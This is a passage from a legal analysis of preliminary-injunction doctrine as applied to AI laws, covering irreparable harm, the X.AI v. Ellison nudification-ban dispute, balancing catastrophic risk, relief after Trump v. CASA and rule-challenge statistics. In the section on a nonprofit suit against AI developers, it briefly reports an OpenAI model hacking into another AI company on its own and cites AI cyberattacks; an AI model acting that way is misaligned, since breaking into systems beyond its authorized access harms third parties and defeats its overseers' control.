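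Much of this order reverses when a federal agency acts without a new statute. An agency that required models to be tested or licensed before release would be claiming the sort of sweeping power that triggers the major questions doctrine, while a confidential survey of industry may fit comfortably within existing statutes.

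## How judges weigh irreparable harm

A court can deny a preliminary injunction solely because the challenger has not shown that waiting for the final judgment would do it lasting damage, even if its case against the law is strong. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, requires harm that is "certain and great" and imminent, a standard that Judge Benton repeated in *Revenue Management Solutions, LLC v. Commerce Bank* (2026).

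Companies that challenge AI laws mostly point to the money they would spend on compliance, the speech they would lose and the secrets they would have to publish. Courts disagree about whether each of these counts as irreparable harm, so the same evidence can be enough in one part of the country and not in another.

### Compliance costs

A court can normally repair a financial loss by ordering the losing side to pay damages. But a company that spends money to obey an invalid law usually cannot get it back. The APA lets people sue a federal agency only for relief "other than money damages", and states are immune from most damages suits in federal court. Under *Ex parte Young*, a challenger can get an order against future enforcement but cannot recover money already spent.

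The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, said in *Texas v. EPA* (2016) that the cost of complying with a regulation later held invalid is "almost always" irreparable harm. In that case it halted a federal plan to reduce haze from power plants. In *Restaurant Law Center v. Department of Labor* (2023), it applied this reasoning to the cost of keeping track of how tipped workers spend their time. The costs only had to be more than trivial.

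The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to federal agency rules, is much stricter. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), it refused to suspend federal orders about natural gas contracts and held that economic loss does not, by itself, count as irreparable harm. A recoverable loss counts only if it threatens the existence of the business. The court said less about unrecoverable losses, and trial judges in Washington have disagreed about them since. Some accept them as irreparable, while others still require the loss to be severe for a company of that size, because otherwise almost every company could meet the requirement for almost every federal rule.

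That objection is a good one, because a requirement that everyone meets cannot separate urgent cases from ordinary ones. But the Fifth Circuit reads "irreparable" more naturally. The underlying disagreement between the courts is whether the harm must be serious as well as permanent. The Supreme Court has leaned toward the Fifth Circuit without settling the question. When it ended the federal pandemic ban on evictions in 2021, it counted rent that landlords might never recover, and when it halted an air-pollution plan in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it mentioned unrecoverable compliance costs. The sums in both cases were enormous, so the decisions offer little guidance on small ones.

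For the frontier safety laws, the dispute over irreparable harm is mostly about small compliance costs. Writing and publishing a safety framework takes staff time, but it does not threaten the survival of a company that trains the largest models. The Second Circuit, which would hear a challenge to the RAISE Act, said in *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2005) that ordinary compliance costs are typically insufficient to show irreparable harm. The Ninth Circuit, which would hear a challenge to California's SB 53, is more willing to treat financial losses as irreparable when government immunity prevents a company from recovering them.

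The Eighth Circuit has precedents on both sides. In *Revenue Management Solutions*, a software company claimed that a bank had copied its product. The company's economic expert testified that it "may" have to cut its prices, but admitted that he knew of no cuts so far. The judges found this too speculative and said that a company can win back lost customers by competing for them. But Benton distinguished *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996), in which the same court found irreparable harm because the companies could not sue anyone for their losses or fully make them up in the market. A company that challenges a state law is usually in that position too.

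### Lost speech

The leading case on irreparable harm to speech is *Elrod v. Burns* (1976). A newly elected Democratic sheriff in Chicago had fired or threatened to fire Republican employees who would not support his party. Three justices wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is irreparable injury, and a majority of the Supreme Court adopted that statement in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020). Many courts now presume irreparable harm once a speech claim looks likely to succeed.

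The Eighth Circuit no longer does so consistently. In *Maixner v. Eidsness*, a North Dakota family had criticized the local park board at a public meeting, and the board then refused to renew the leases on their campsites. The trial judge thought their First Amendment claim would probably succeed and presumed that they met the rest of the test. In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the injunction. It read *Elrod* as a case about people whose speech was under threat when they asked for an injunction. The Maixners could still speak at park board meetings. They had lost their campsites, but they were seeking $450,000 for that loss, which a court could award later.

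Five weeks later, the same court ordered an injunction in a speech case without discussing irreparable harm separately. Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, held that Minnesota probably could not punish a group for saying that felons still on supervised release may not vote. He spent most of his opinion on the merits and, at the end, cited the precedent that the trial judge in the campsite case had relied on for the presumption. Two of the three judges, Raymond Gruender and Jonathan Kobes, sat on both panels.

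The two decisions are compatible if the test is whether the law is stopping someone from speaking now. The voting group wanted to keep making its argument, and a county had already filed a claim against it, while the campsite family had been punished for something they had finished saying. The Sixth Circuit made a similar distinction in *Hess v. Oakland County*, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. Hess had said "hang Joe for treason" in a courthouse lobby, and prosecutors had charged him under a law against terrorist threats and then dropped the charge. The court thought his speech claim could succeed but refused an injunction against another prosecution because he had not shown irreparable harm.

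A company under a disclosure law resembles the voting group, since it has to publish words it would rather not, and a later victory cannot make readers forget them. The comparison is harder to make for a company that sells a tool. Minnesota argued in the nudification case that any speech interest belonged to the people using Grok, not to xAI. If that is right, xAI's losses are mostly commercial, and it cannot rely much on *Elrod*.

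### Disclosed trade secrets

Disclosure of a trade secret is probably the easiest of these harms to explain to a judge. Once competitors have read it, no court order can make it secret again, and the Eighth Circuit has said that disclosing a single secret can be enough to show irreparable harm. A challenger still has to argue that disclosure would cause this harm. Revenue Management Solutions discussed trade secrets at length in arguing that it would win, but in its argument about harm it mentioned them only in a few parentheses and wrote mainly about lost profits. The judges therefore treated the harm as lost profits, which money could repair.

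The company and the bank had even agreed in their contract that damages would be inadequate and that either side had a right to an injunction. Benton said that parties cannot bind a federal court in that way.

Irreparable harm is also harder to show when a government requires the developer to disclose a trade secret. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally have no reason to enjoin a taking while the owner can sue for compensation. A state can therefore argue that even a permanent loss of secrecy is reparable. The developer can reply that nobody knows how to price a secret training method after every competitor has seen it. Courts have not settled the question for AI disclosures.

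### Harm to the state and the public

A judge must also consider the harm of halting a valid law. States usually begin by citing *Maryland v. King* (2012). Maryland collected DNA from people arrested for violent crimes, and its highest court had ruled that this violated the Fourth Amendment. Chief Justice John Roberts, acting alone on an emergency request, let the state continue while it appealed. He wrote that a state suffers "a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court stops it from carrying out a statute that its elected representatives passed. He also mentioned a more concrete harm, the loss of DNA matches from arrestees, which had led to 58 prosecutions in about three years. The full Court upheld the program in 2013.

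Courts have argued about how much weight the sentence deserves. The Ninth Circuit noted in 2014 that it came from individual justices, not from an opinion of the Court. Four years later, in *Abbott v. Perez*, a majority of the Court said that a state suffers irreparable harm when it cannot enforce its election maps. Federal officials make similar arguments. In January 2026 the Eighth Circuit suspended an order restricting federal agents, partly because its vague terms might make the agents hesitate to do lawful work, according to the excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy.

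The injury a state suffers whenever a court blocks one of its laws cannot help a judge tell one law from another. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule that nobody has a legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law. Posner's inequality suggests a sensible way to combine the two, which is to give the state's injury more weight the more likely the law is to be upheld. Judges often write as if the injury must count either fully or not at all.

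Evidence of danger to actual people strengthens the state's side, and Minnesota had a lot of it. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes three women who testified to the legislature after a man they trusted made fake pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One missed two months of work and went into debt. The brief also cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

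But constitutional rights sometimes outweigh public safety. In the *Roman Catholic Diocese* case, the Supreme Court halted New York's limits on attendance at religious services in areas with many COVID-19 infections. The Court noted that the state had no evidence of outbreaks at the churches and synagogues that sued and that less restrictive rules were available.

*NetChoice v. Fitch* (2025) had the opposite outcome. A Mississippi law requires social media platforms to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. A trial judge blocked it for several of NetChoice's members, the Fifth Circuit suspended his order without explanation, and in August 2025 the Supreme Court left that suspension in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh concurred. He thought the law was probably unconstitutional and noted that seven other federal trial courts had blocked similar ones, but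 said NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it "at this time".

Kavanaugh did not say which harms he had in mind. If he thought NetChoice had, say, an 80 percent chance of winning, then to justify refusing an injunction under Posner's inequality, the harm to Mississippi from a wrong injunction would have to be at least four times the harm to the platforms from a wrong refusal. He made no such comparison. He was also writing only for himself, about a request to undo an appeals court's order, which is harder to win than a request for an ordinary injunction. Still, states now cite *Fitch* as an example of a court leaving a law in force despite a strong speech claim against it.

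### When the challenger waits

A company that asks a court for emergency relief will have to explain any delay in asking. In *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), Republican voters in Maryland asked for an injunction against an election map six years after the state adopted it. The Supreme Court refused and said that challengers must generally show "reasonable diligence", even when they claim a violation of their speech rights.

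The Eighth Circuit applied this to an AI law in February 2026. In May 2023, Minnesota had made it a crime to spread a deceptive deepfake shortly before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Christopher Kohls, whose Kamala Harris parody also led to the California litigation, sued in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. She had shared a post by Elon Musk containing the video, without a label saying it was a parody. They asked for a preliminary injunction on 11 October 2024, more than 16 months after the legislature passed the law.

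The trial judge found that Kohls lacked standing because he labeled his videos as parodies, and the law covers only deepfakes that a reasonable person would take to be real. She found that Franson had standing but denied Franson's request for an injunction because of the delay in seeking it. The Eighth Circuit affirmed both rulings in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026). Neither court decided whether the law was constitutional.

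Franson gave several reasons for waiting. She said the legislature had amended the law in July 2024, but the amendment changed only the penalties and the periods when the ban applied. She also said there had been no federal elections in 2023, but there had been state and local ones, and by her own account she shared such videos about politicians in general. Her own vote for the law probably did not help her. Her strongest argument was that under *Elrod* even a short loss of speech is irreparable, so waiting should not matter. Colloton answered that *Benisek*, unlike *Elrod*, involved a delay.

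The challengers then lost more time by appealing the January 2025 refusal and agreeing to pause the case in the trial court, which Colloton thought could probably have reached a final decision in the meantime. Their lawyer said they had wanted "guidance" from the appeals court on the constitutional questions. The appeals court gave none, but said Franson could still seek a permanent injunction at the end of the case.

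In March, HLLI (2026), the nonprofit law firm representing the plaintiffs, asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision conflicted with earlier precedent. The court was still relying on the decision in July, in the campsite case. Kohls did get an injunction in California, where he had sued immediately.

Treating delay as evidence against irreparable harm makes most sense when the challenger has been living under the law, since someone who puts up with a ban for 16 months is probably not suffering much from it. It makes less sense before a law takes effect, because the company has not yet been harmed and may need time to work out what the law requires and whether it can comply. A judge might still object that a late suit leaves the court and the state too little time to prepare, but that objection is about fairness to them and has little bearing on whether the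 harm is real.

### *X.AI v. Ellison*

The dispute over Minnesota's nudification ban, whose steps the table lists in order, involved nearly all of these arguments.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Governor signs the ban | 0 |
| 27 July | xAI sues | 81 |
| 29 July | xAI asks for a restraining order and a preliminary injunction | 83 |
| 31 July | Judge Frank refuses the restraining order | 85 |
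| 1 August | The ban takes effect | 86 |
| 19 August | Frank hears argument on the preliminary injunction | 104 |
| 4 September | Frank refuses the injunction and xAI appeals | 120 |
| 9 September | Reports say that Frank has also refused an injunction pending appeal | 125 |
| 2 October | The Eighth Circuit halts enforcement during the appeal | 148 |

Before ruling on the restraining order, Frank told both sides to try to agree on a pause so that he could hear the case on a normal schedule, but they could not. His order, which AI Challenge Watch links to, compares xAI's delay with Franson's and relies on the trial court's view that she could have sued on the day the law passed. But Franson had waited 16 months, while xAI had waited less than three and sued before the law applied.

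The state's better comparison was with Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day as the law xAI challenged. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, opponents of that ban filed three suits between 19 May and 3 June, which left time for full written and oral argument. The ruling the Office cites from those cases is dated 27 July, the day xAI filed its complaint. xAI, a large company with good lawyers, could evidently have sued sooner.

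The Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

xAI's evidence of harm had several parts. It pointed to the law's penalties, which for 100,000 images would come to $50 billion, an example that TechSpot quotes from its complaint. It also said that changing Grok would cost it money and users. But by the time Frank ruled, xAI had already disabled nudification for people in Minnesota, and it was blocking or filtering over 10 percent more of their image-editing prompts, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Frank found that xAI had not shown that the losses it feared were likely to happen soon.

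Complying with a rule makes the threat of penalties look remote, but a company that refuses to comply in order to keep the threat real risks incurring them. The better argument for a company that complies is that every day of compliance deprives it of speech or money it cannot recover.

Frank was not persuaded. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". The winning side selected these quotations, but AI Challenge Watch describes the ruling the same way. *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reports that he refused, for the same reasons, to halt the law during xAI's appeal.

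The Eighth Circuit then granted xAI's request in a single sentence, without giving reasons (Carmenaty, 2026, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*). The attorney general's office said it strongly disagreed and would keep defending the law. No later ruling in the appeal was known as of early December 2026.

The order does not establish that Frank got the law wrong. The judges weigh the considerations for themselves when they decide whether to grant an injunction pending appeal, but on a full appeal they would ask whether he had abused his discretion, a standard that favors the trial judge. His ruling remains under review, and xAI could still lose.

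The order has at least four plausible explanations. The judges may have thought that 81 days was not an unreasonable wait. They may have treated lost speech as irreparable, as their colleagues had done in the voting case six weeks earlier. They may have thought that xAI could not recover its costs. The state argued in its brief that the company's losses were "readily compensable with damages", but Minnesota is generally immune from suits for damages, and under *Iowa Utilities Board* losses that cannot be recovered for that reason are irreparable. Or the judges may have been convinced that the ban was unconstitutional.

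Frank did not write about that last question. If a trial judge leaves the law in force only because of harm and delay, and the appeals judges see the harm differently, the state has no trial court ruling that its law is probably valid to answer the constitutional objection. A state would therefore be safer with a ruling that also found the challenger unlikely to win, though judges like to avoid constitutional questions they do not need to decide.

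So a trial judge's refusal on grounds of harm is useful to a state but not very reliable, and it may last only a few weeks. A challenger's win before a trial judge is similarly unreliable, as NetChoice found in Mississippi, where an unexplained order favored the state. In *Kohls*, however, the Eighth Circuit upheld a refusal on much the same grounds as Frank's, although the delay there was far longer. One reversal is too little evidence to tell how often such refusals are overturned. Neither a legislature nor a company can learn from an unexplained order what it should have done differently.

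### A small chance of catastrophe

In the nudification case, Minnesota could point to victims, but a state defending a law aimed at frontier developers, such as SB 53, would mostly have to point to the risk of disasters that have not happened and may be unlikely in any given year. *Winter*, however, requires that harm be likely. A one percent chance of an accident that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, but the accident is still unlikely.

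The requirement applies to the challenger, so it matters less than it seems to when a state is defending its law. Judges consider harm to the state later, when they weigh the harms to each side and the public interest, and the Supreme Court set no minimum probability for that harm. In *Winter*, the justices gave great weight to the danger of deploying a fleet poorly trained to detect submarines, without requiring the Navy to show that an attack was likely.

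An example with invented numbers shows how Posner's inequality could apply here. Suppose a developer would spend $2 million complying with a safety law, could never recover the money, and has a 70 percent chance of winning. Its side of the inequality is $1.4 million. Suppose also that halting the law during the case would raise the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in 10,000. The expected harm is $10 million. Multiplying that by the 30 percent chance that the law is valid gives $3 million for the state's side, so the law should stay in force. If the added risk is one in 100,000, the state's side falls to $300,000 and the developer should get its injunction.

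Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart with current evidence, and it is hard to quantify the harm of lost speech. Judges also have good reason to distrust such arithmetic. If the imagined disaster is big enough, multiplying its harm by its probability will justify almost any restriction, however weak the evidence. A more workable approach would be to ask the state for a credible account of how the accident could happen and how the law would make it less likely. A duty to secure a model's weights against theft is fairly directly connected to preventing an accident, while the connection is looser for a duty to publish a framework, because its effect depends on what developers, regulators and the public do with the information.

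Plaintiffs are in a much worse position when they ask a court to stop a dangerous technology that no statute forbids. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. The Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing to sue, so the risk was never seriously weighed in the case.

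On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI brought a more serious case of this kind. The four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the targets as systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks".

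Here the people who fear the catastrophe bear the burden. They have better evidence than the collider's opponents had. Their complaint cites documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity. Swenson also mentions that in July an OpenAI model hacked into another AI company on its own.

The plaintiffs may also face an easier test because they sued in state court. If they ask for a preliminary injunction, the judge will apply California's standard, which weighs the likelihood of success against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Under *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a stronger showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This gives the plaintiffs more room to argue that the harm, though improbable, would be immense. But they still need some prospect of winning, and no legislature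 has passed a statute requiring companies to stop building models.

The plaintiffs' biggest problem is probably the remedy, because the harm that would justify a complete freeze is the one they can prove least. They have the strongest proof for hacking, which a judge could address with narrower orders about testing and security. The five companies would also certainly and immediately lose a great deal under a freeze, while developers outside the suit could carry on, so the judge would have to ask how much the order would reduce the danger.

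If a developer challenged SB 53, California could use much of the same evidence. The state would be defending a modest reporting law instead of asking for a freeze, and the developer would have to prove irreparable harm. Developers that have publicly warned about catastrophic risks would have trouble telling a judge that the state's concern is imaginary. They could still argue that the law compels speech and does little to reduce those risks.

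## Who is freed from a rule when a court blocks it

A court order that blocks a rule may exempt everyone the rule covers or only the company that sued. Exempting one factory from a rule that covers thousands makes little difference to the public, but frontier AI laws cover so few companies that exempting one can undo much of the law's effect.

### Injunctions after *Trump v. CASA*

Before 2025, federal judges often issued universal injunctions, which barred the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court considered three of them, all against President Trump's executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States to foreign parents. The government asked the justices to narrow the injunctions to the people, groups and states that had sued, not to decide whether the order was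 lawful.

The justices mostly agreed, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that universal injunctions probably exceed the power that Congress gave federal courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789. A judge may give the plaintiffs "complete relief", and other people may benefit only incidentally. In Barrett's example, one resident wins an order to turn off a neighbor's loud music, and the rest of the street benefits too because no narrower order would work.

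The Court found that the individuals and groups did not need a universal injunction, but it left lower courts to decide whether the states did. The Ninth Circuit decided that they did, because people move between states. Nationwide injunctions became less common after the Court's ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) lists 34 against federal policies in the five months before the ruling and 16 in the year after it. The service notes that Trump also issued fewer executive orders in the second period, so *CASA* may not explain the whole drop.

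*CASA* concerned a federal policy, but the same limit applies when a company sues a state official in federal court. If xAI sues a state on its own and wins an injunction, the order should ordinarily protect only xAI, and the attorney general could still enforce the law against everyone else. xAI would have trouble arguing that complete relief requires a broader order, since a court can fully protect one developer while its competitors remain bound. If the law also penalizes businesses that build products on xAI's model, xAI might do better by arguing that an order protecting only itself could leave it with few buyers.

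A court's precedent can free more companies from a rule than its order does. If a federal appeals court holds in a published opinion that a law is invalid on its face, trial judges in that region must follow that holding when the next company sues. A trial judge's preliminary injunction does not bind other judges, but the next company can cite it.

A trade association can also seek a broader order by suing on behalf of its members, as NetChoice does. *CASA* did not settle whether an association can win relief for members it has not identified. If it can, a company could escape a rule by joining the association.

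In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The plaintiffs in *CASA* turned their case into a class action after the ruling and won an injunction for the whole class. This works less well for frontier developers, because the federal rules require a class so large that joining every member as a plaintiff would be impractical, whereas ten companies can sue together. Courts disagree about emergency orders for a class that a judge has not yet approved. The Supreme Court allowed one in May 2025, but the Eighth Circuit objected in 2026 that relief for a broad unapproved class was "just a universal injunction by another name".

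The federal government is probably the plaintiff best placed to get a state AI law blocked for everyone. If the Justice Department sued California on the ground that federal law overrides SB 53, it would claim to be injured by the state's enforcement of the law against anyone. A court could then give it complete relief only by stopping all enforcement.

### Does a stay of a federal rule protect everyone?

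Challengers to a federal agency rule may have an easier way to halt it for everyone. The Court said in a footnote in *CASA* that it was not deciding whether the APA lets courts vacate agency rules, and it also did not rule on section 705 stays.

The textual argument for universal stays is that a section 705 stay postpones a rule's effective date, which is normally the same for everyone. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026), by a Stanford law professor who filed a brief against the government's position in *CASA*, adds a historical argument. The *CASA* majority defended suits against state officials under *Ex parte Young* by citing American cases from the 1820s and 1873. Sohoni argues that if practice decades after the Judiciary Act of 1789 helps show what that Act allows, then practice after the APA was enacted in 1946 should help show what the APA allows. By 1954 the Supreme Court had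 affirmed an order vacating FCC rules on radio and television giveaway shows.

Critics read the APA more narrowly. The law professor John Harrison argues that section 706's instruction to "set aside" an unlawful rule means only that courts should not follow the rule in deciding the case before them. *Nationwide Injunctions and Federal Regulatory Programs* (Clopton, Sohoni and Stiglitz, 2024) summarizes his view along with several others. If he is right, even a final win frees only the challenger, and it would be odd for an interim stay to do more. Section 705 also limits a stay to what is necessary to prevent irreparable injury, so if only the challenger has proved an injury, suspending the rule for the challenger alone should be enough.

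The narrower reading would also limit who can sue. Nachmany (2025), in *Vacatur as Complete Relief*, notes that it could be a problem for third parties that a rule does not regulate. If a nonprofit thought a federal AI safety rule was too weak, a court's promise to disregard the rule in cases against the nonprofit would not help, because the agency would never bring such a case.

Court practice supports universal vacatur, and a majority of the Supreme Court may too. Sohoni counts at least five justices who, in an August 2025 case about research grants, seemed to assume that a trial court can vacate unlawful agency guidance. But that assumption concerned vacatur at the end of a case. The words "to the extent necessary" appear in section 705 but not in section 706, so a justice could accept universal vacatur and still want narrower stays. Justice Kavanaugh appears to accept both universal vacatur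 and equally broad stays, since he wrote in *CASA* that challengers may ask a court to "preliminarily" set aside a new rule.

In May 2026, the Fifth Circuit suspended a 2023 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision that let patients get the abortion drug mifepristone by mail. Louisiana had challenged the decision, and a trial judge had refused to suspend it despite thinking the state would probably win. Duncan (2026), in *State of Louisiana v. Food & Drug Administration*, accepted that this stay would have nationwide effect and saw no conflict with *CASA*, because *CASA* did not concern remedies under the APA. He cited an earlier ruling of the same court that a section 705 stay "temporarily voids the challenged authority".

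Thirteen days later the Supreme Court put that order on hold, according to Mealey's *High Court Grants Stay Of Order Requiring In-Person Visits For Mifepristone* (2026). One dissent in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026) argued that the drug's makers could not claim irreparable harm from losing the profits of a "criminal enterprise". The justices may have doubted that Louisiana had standing, or weighed the harms differently, so the hold does not mean that they rejected universal stays. In July the Congressional Research Service still cited the Fifth Circuit's decision and one from the Ninth Circuit as examples of courts refusing to extend *CASA* to class actions or APA remedies. No Supreme Court decision settling the question was known by early December 2026.

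For AI, this dispute would matter most if the FCC adopted a disclosure standard that overrode state laws. Suppose only California challenged the standard and won a stay. If the stay suspended the standard for everyone, New York and Illinois could also resume enforcing their own disclosure laws. If the stay protected only California, developers would follow state law there and the federal standard everywhere else.

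### An example with ten developers

Suppose a state safety law covers ten companies, A to J, which account for the following shares of all frontier training. The companies and shares are hypothetical.

| Company | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 28% | 22% | 16% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

The effect of an injunction depends heavily on who sues:

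| Who the order protects | Companies freed | Training freed | Training still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| J alone | 1 | 1% | 99% |
| A alone | 1 | 28% | 72% |
| H, I and J | 3 | 6% | 94% |
| A, B and C | 3 | 66% | 34% |
| Members of a trade association, A to H | 8 | 97% | 3% |
| Everyone | 10 | 100% | 0% |

If three of the ten developers, chosen at random, sued, they would do 30 percent of the training on average. But plaintiffs are not a random sample, because the largest companies can most easily afford a suit and have the most to lose from a costly law, although they may also care more about their relations with regulators. The association's order is limited to its members, as *CASA* requires, but it leaves the law applying only to the two smallest developers. The ban on universal injunctions protects the state much less for a law like this than for one covering thousands of businesses.

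A company's share of training is also an imperfect guide to how much safety the public loses when a court exempts it. If A already tests its models carefully and would continue without the law, exempting it changes little. D, by contrast, might sue because it would have to change a lot to comply. Exempting D could then be worse than exempting A, even though D does barely a third as much training. Companies have more reason to sue over a law that would change what they do, so the ones that win exemptions may tend to be the ones the law was most needed for.

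### The companies still bound

An order limited to one company can also put its competitors at a disadvantage. Suppose the law makes every developer wait 30 days before a release so that an outside auditor can check its safety tests. If a court exempts only developer A, developer B must still wait the 30 days and may lose customers to A. The disadvantage is smaller if the law only requires developers to publish a safety framework, because that does not delay a release.

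B then has a new reason to sue, as well as A's court papers to copy and a favorable ruling to cite. How much the papers and ruling help depends on why A won. If the judge found the law invalid on its face, B can make the same argument. If A won because the law would expose its own trade secrets, B has to prove that it has secrets too. For the same reason, a win for xAI on its speech and takings claims against California's training-data law would not automatically carry over to its competitors.

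B takes a risk if it waits for the ruling in A's case before suing. A judge may ask why B did not sue earlier if the law was doing it irreparable harm, as the Eighth Circuit's decisions on delay show. B could reasonably answer that its competitive harm began only when the court exempted A, but that answer suggests that B could tolerate the law itself.

Before *CASA*, a developer could let a competitor pay for the lawsuit and hope for an injunction that covered everyone. Now it has more reason to join the suit or an association that brings one. A company that publicly supports the law may prefer to ask the state to pause enforcement until the appeal is over. No known AI case shows which option competitors would choose. OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the training-data law while xAI fought it, but xAI never won an exemption from it, so the other two were never put at a disadvantage.

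The Congressional Research Service notes that a government that loses to a single plaintiff may choose not to appeal so that it can keep enforcing the policy against everyone else. That might make sense for the state if only J had won. If A had won, the state would give up enforcement over more than a quarter of the regulated activity, and every other company would ask why it still had to comply.

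### What agency officials told researchers

Clopton, Sohoni and Stiglitz wrote their study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They counted universal orders and interviewed or surveyed officials at more than a dozen federal agencies about how they comply with such orders.

Most officials said universal orders were fairly easy to follow. They stop work, ask the Justice Department what the order means and tell the relevant staff. Their main complaint was vague wording. An injunction against the government's estimates of the damage from carbon emissions left several agencies unsure whether they could still use the figures in research. Some stopped more work than they may have needed to, partly because they feared being held in contempt. For a short time, one court was pushing the Interior Department toward environmental reviews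 while this injunction restricted the figures it could use in them.

Few officials had dealt with orders limited to particular parties, so many of their answers were hypothetical. An Energy Department official said that setting aside a rule only for the plaintiffs would be hard to comply with and would raise "competition issues". Interior officials thought it would be "very difficult". A health department official saw an advantage in such orders, because it is clear whom they protect and those parties will tell the agency if it makes a mistake. The Small Business Administration had experience with such orders. When courts stopped it from applying its pandemic loan rules to certain strip clubs, it continued to apply them to other businesses.

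The interviews took place before *CASA* and covered federal agencies, not state attorneys general. Sohoni is a leading defender of universal vacatur, though the study quotes officials on both sides. Its findings on practical difficulty probably apply only weakly to frontier AI laws, because an attorney general can easily keep track of which of ten companies a court has exempted. Treating competitors differently would be the harder problem, as the Energy official suggested.

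Clopton and colleagues also found that some agencies respond to a limited order by treating it as if it covered everyone. If a state attorney general did the same after one company won an injunction, the rule would be paused for the whole industry. But officials do not always have that choice. An Agriculture Department official said his agency had to keep carrying out a statute for everyone the injunction did not cover, because "the government operates in law, not in equity".

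## How often new rules are challenged and blocked

Claims about how often courts block rules may use any of three rates: the share of new rules that anyone challenges, the share of requests for interim relief that judges grant, and the share of challenged rules that courts eventually strike down. Each rate has a different denominator, so confusing them can mislead. In one sample of court decisions, for example, federal agencies lost more than half the time, but nobody sues over most federal rules.

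### How many rules end up in court

*Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, has the best figures on how often federal rules are challenged. It covers all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued between 1996 and the end of the first Trump administration. Most earlier studies started from court opinions, so they could not count the rules that nobody challenged. The "major" category, which comes from the Congressional Review Act, mostly covers rules that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Challengers sued over 397 of the 1,870 rules, or 21 percent. The share rose from just under 17 percent of major rules under Clinton to just over 28 percent in Trump's first term.

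Courts issued at least one opinion on 320 of those 397 rules, and 49 percent of the 320 survived entirely. The other 163 or so, about 9 percent of all 1,870 major rules, lost at least in part.

Litigation rates and outcomes vary widely between agencies. Challengers sued over 18 percent of the major rules from the Department of Health and Human Services and 76 percent of those from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA rules also did worse in court, where only 36 percent of those ruled on survived entirely. If courts ruled on the usual share of EPA cases, about four in ten of all its major rules lost at least partly in court. The FCC's rules survived entirely almost three-quarters of the time. That is mildly encouraging for the AI disclosure standard the FCC may write, but its past rules mostly concerned communications, where its authority is much clearer, and many of them benefited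 from *Chevron* deference.

*Litigating EPA Rules* (Coglianese and Walters, 2020) reviewed evidence from the agency's first fifty years and found "a fairly modest rate" of judicial review and invalidation. For decades, journalists, officials and scholars had repeated a claim by William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, that 80 percent of its rules ended up in court. Coglianese and Walters explain that this number was a rough guess. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* reports that courts reviewed only 8 percent, or about seven, of a group of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants.

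These findings differ because they cover different sets of rules and count challenges differently. EPA has issued tens of thousands of rules, and few of them matter enough for a company to pay lawyers to fight them. Ruckelshaus's estimate was far off for EPA rules in general but quite close for major ones. Wagner also counted only challenges that an appeals court decided, while Dimenstein and colleagues counted every major rule that was challenged.

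A low challenge rate does not show that companies accepted strict rules, either, because a company that gets what it wants while an agency is still writing a rule has no reason to sue. Wagner found that industry and EPA officials worked out most of the air-pollution rules with no input from anyone else. She suggests that the threat of an expensive lawsuit gives industry leverage at that stage.

A binding federal rule on frontier AI would probably be major, and it would apply to companies that can easily afford to litigate. EPA's 76 percent is therefore a better guide to its chance of being challenged than the 21 percent for all major rules or Wagner's 8 percent.

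### How often judges halt a federal rule early

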